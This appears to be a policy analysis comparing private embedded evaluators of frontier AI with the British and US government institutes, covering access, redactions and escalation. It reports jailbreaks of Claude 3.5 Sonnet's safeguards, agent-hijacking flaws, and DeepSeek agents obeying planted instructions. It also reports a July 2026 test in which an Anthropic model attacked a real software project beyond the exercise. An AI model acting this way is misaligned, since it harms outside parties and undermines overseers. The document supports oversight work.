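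Apollo can publish what it hears in an approved conversation only if it finds independent evidence or OpenAI formally confirms it, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an engineer said that a monitoring system had been off for a week, for example, Apollo would need a log or similar evidence, or OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, the terms would let Apollo report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumors, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish accurate information.

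According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is easier to justify for a security flaw than for an embarrassing management failure.

METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. It will set its own priorities within the access OpenAI gives it, and look especially for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks more like contract work than assessment, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

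AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) provides a useful standard for judging outside assessments. More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed it, although some of them work for evaluators that would benefit from it. It calls for evaluators to have the same access as a company's own senior risk staff, candid one-on-one conversations with employees, funding that would continue even if their report were unflattering, and no other significant business with the company.

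METR's access at Anthropic comes fairly close to meeting the first condition, while Apollo's and Transluce's access at OpenAI clearly doesn't meet it. Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. But OpenAI does well on another of the forum's conditions, direct contact with a company's board. Transluce will give its complete findings, including whatever the public version leaves out, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above OpenAI's management. Transluce can also take complaints to the committee.

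### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has publicly criticized Anthropic several times, which is some evidence of independence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) replied in May that the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its employees used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

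METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also drew on material that Anthropic had shared for a previous review, including a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from an earlier public report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the February report in response. Because the model was already on sale, the review could improve the argument for releasing it but could not change the decision to do so.

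A disagreement between METR and Anthropic shows what an assessor can learn from private documents. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a great deal, but said the speedup was less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in a private version was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement may have been true, but people who saw only the public report couldn't tell how close the estimate was to two.

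METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A developer that judges whether it has crossed its own threshold has an obvious reason to wait for clearer evidence.

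METR's largest study appeared on the same day in November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on it, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

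Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks have grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speedup. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and that tasks with clear answers may be a poor guide to messier work.

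According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check it and have to trust METR about what it means.

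A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British office, replied on December 4 that the company couldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and said that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions.

This is the clearest case so far of a developer showing a private assessor something it refused to show public officials. It supports the claim that companies share more when they can control who sees the material. But Anthropic shared the evidence because it could redact the report, so the public got the conclusion without much of the evidence. Still, the study prompted calls for new laws on AI that builds better AI, as NPR reported, and gave the committee something specific to ask about.

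### The two government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, both grew out of institutes their governments announced in November 2023. The British one is much better funded. It started with £100 million, and by 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The American institute received up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 and has had a far smaller team.

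Neither the British institute nor the US government can match the pay at AI companies. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000 a year, and the ordinary US federal pay scale had a maximum a little below $200,000. Thomas estimated the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million. The British institute has still recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. Some experts evidently accept much less money to do this work, and nonprofits like METR probably rely on such people too.

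Neither institute began with the legal power to demand access to a model, so both have relied on agreements with developers. CAISI's first director left in February 2025, and the Trump administration gave the institute its present name and a new mission that June. By April 2026 it was about to get another new director, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

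The institutes have nevertheless found serious problems. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American team tried to get around the model's built-in safeguards with publicly known tricks, and most attempts worked. The institutes published their results about four weeks after the model went on sale.

In 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's product for carrying out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of them led to changes. Nothing METR has published about Anthropic is as good an example of an assessor making a product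 safer, although METR was mostly examining arguments about risk rather than looking for flaws to fix.

CAISI has also assessed models without asking the developer. It could do this with DeepSeek, a Chinese company, because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The finding suited the American government, which wanted people to choose American AI, so it doesn't show that CAISI would be as blunt about OpenAI.

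The British institute has published an account of a failure in its own testing. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, an Anthropic model with internet access attacked a real software project instead of staying within the exercise. The institute said no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, released in October, describes how the institute replayed the scenario to find out why the model did this. Anthropic published its own assessment and called the model's conduct a severe form of dishonesty. The incident damaged the institute's reputation for careful testing, but other evaluators could learn from what went wrong.

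### Are the public bodies slower, less expert or less trusted?

The published work doesn't show that government institutes are slower than private assessors. METR released its main study of Anthropic a week after finishing it, but took until May to publish its review of the February report. The government institutes published their assessment of Claude 3.5 Sonnet about four weeks after the model's release, and the British institute took about three months to explain its July incident. These tasks were too different to compare fairly. A better comparison would give both kinds of assessor the same model on the same day.

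There is also little sign that the institutes' staff are less capable than private evaluators. The British institute has more technical staff than most private evaluators, and CAISI found flaws that OpenAI had missed. CAISI's small budget limits how many models it can examine closely, which is a good reason to give it more money but a weak one to replace it with a private body.

Private assessors may have better access to AI companies than the government institutes do. Developers have shown both institutes unreleased models and details of their safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic have told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography that they keep from everyone else. But METR also saw figures on Anthropic's staffing and computing power and could question its employees. It isn't known whether either institute asked for similar access and was refused, so METR may simply have asked for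 more.

Private evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in August. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. It called both near misses and spent more on security afterwards. Anthropic gave six METR employees broad access two months later, so it evidently still trusted METR.

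### Access without power

No published assessment from either kind of body seems to have stopped the release of a frontier model. That could mean that the models were safe enough, that developers fixed problems quietly, or that assessors had too little influence. Readers can't tell which from public reports, partly because a developer that delayed a model after a private warning might never say so.

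No private regulator has penalized a frontier developer, because none yet has the power to do so. The embedded assessors can only report what they find. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) points out that the companies choose these assessors. The companies could also end most of the arrangements without breaking a law.

The companies that let assessors in are also a biased sample, because a developer with something to hide is less likely to volunteer. Findings at Anthropic are therefore weak evidence about a company that has never given METR access. Companies that do volunteer may still show assessors only the parts they are comfortable showing.

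Even with full access, assessors would disagree about what to measure. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies could publish more of their evidence so that other researchers can help develop those methods, but Anthropic's redactions prevented this.

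GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for escalating serious problems. Escalation is the hardest of these to arrange privately. Transluce can go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could pressure OpenAI's management. If the board sided with management, Transluce could publish a warning, but only about models OpenAI had already released.
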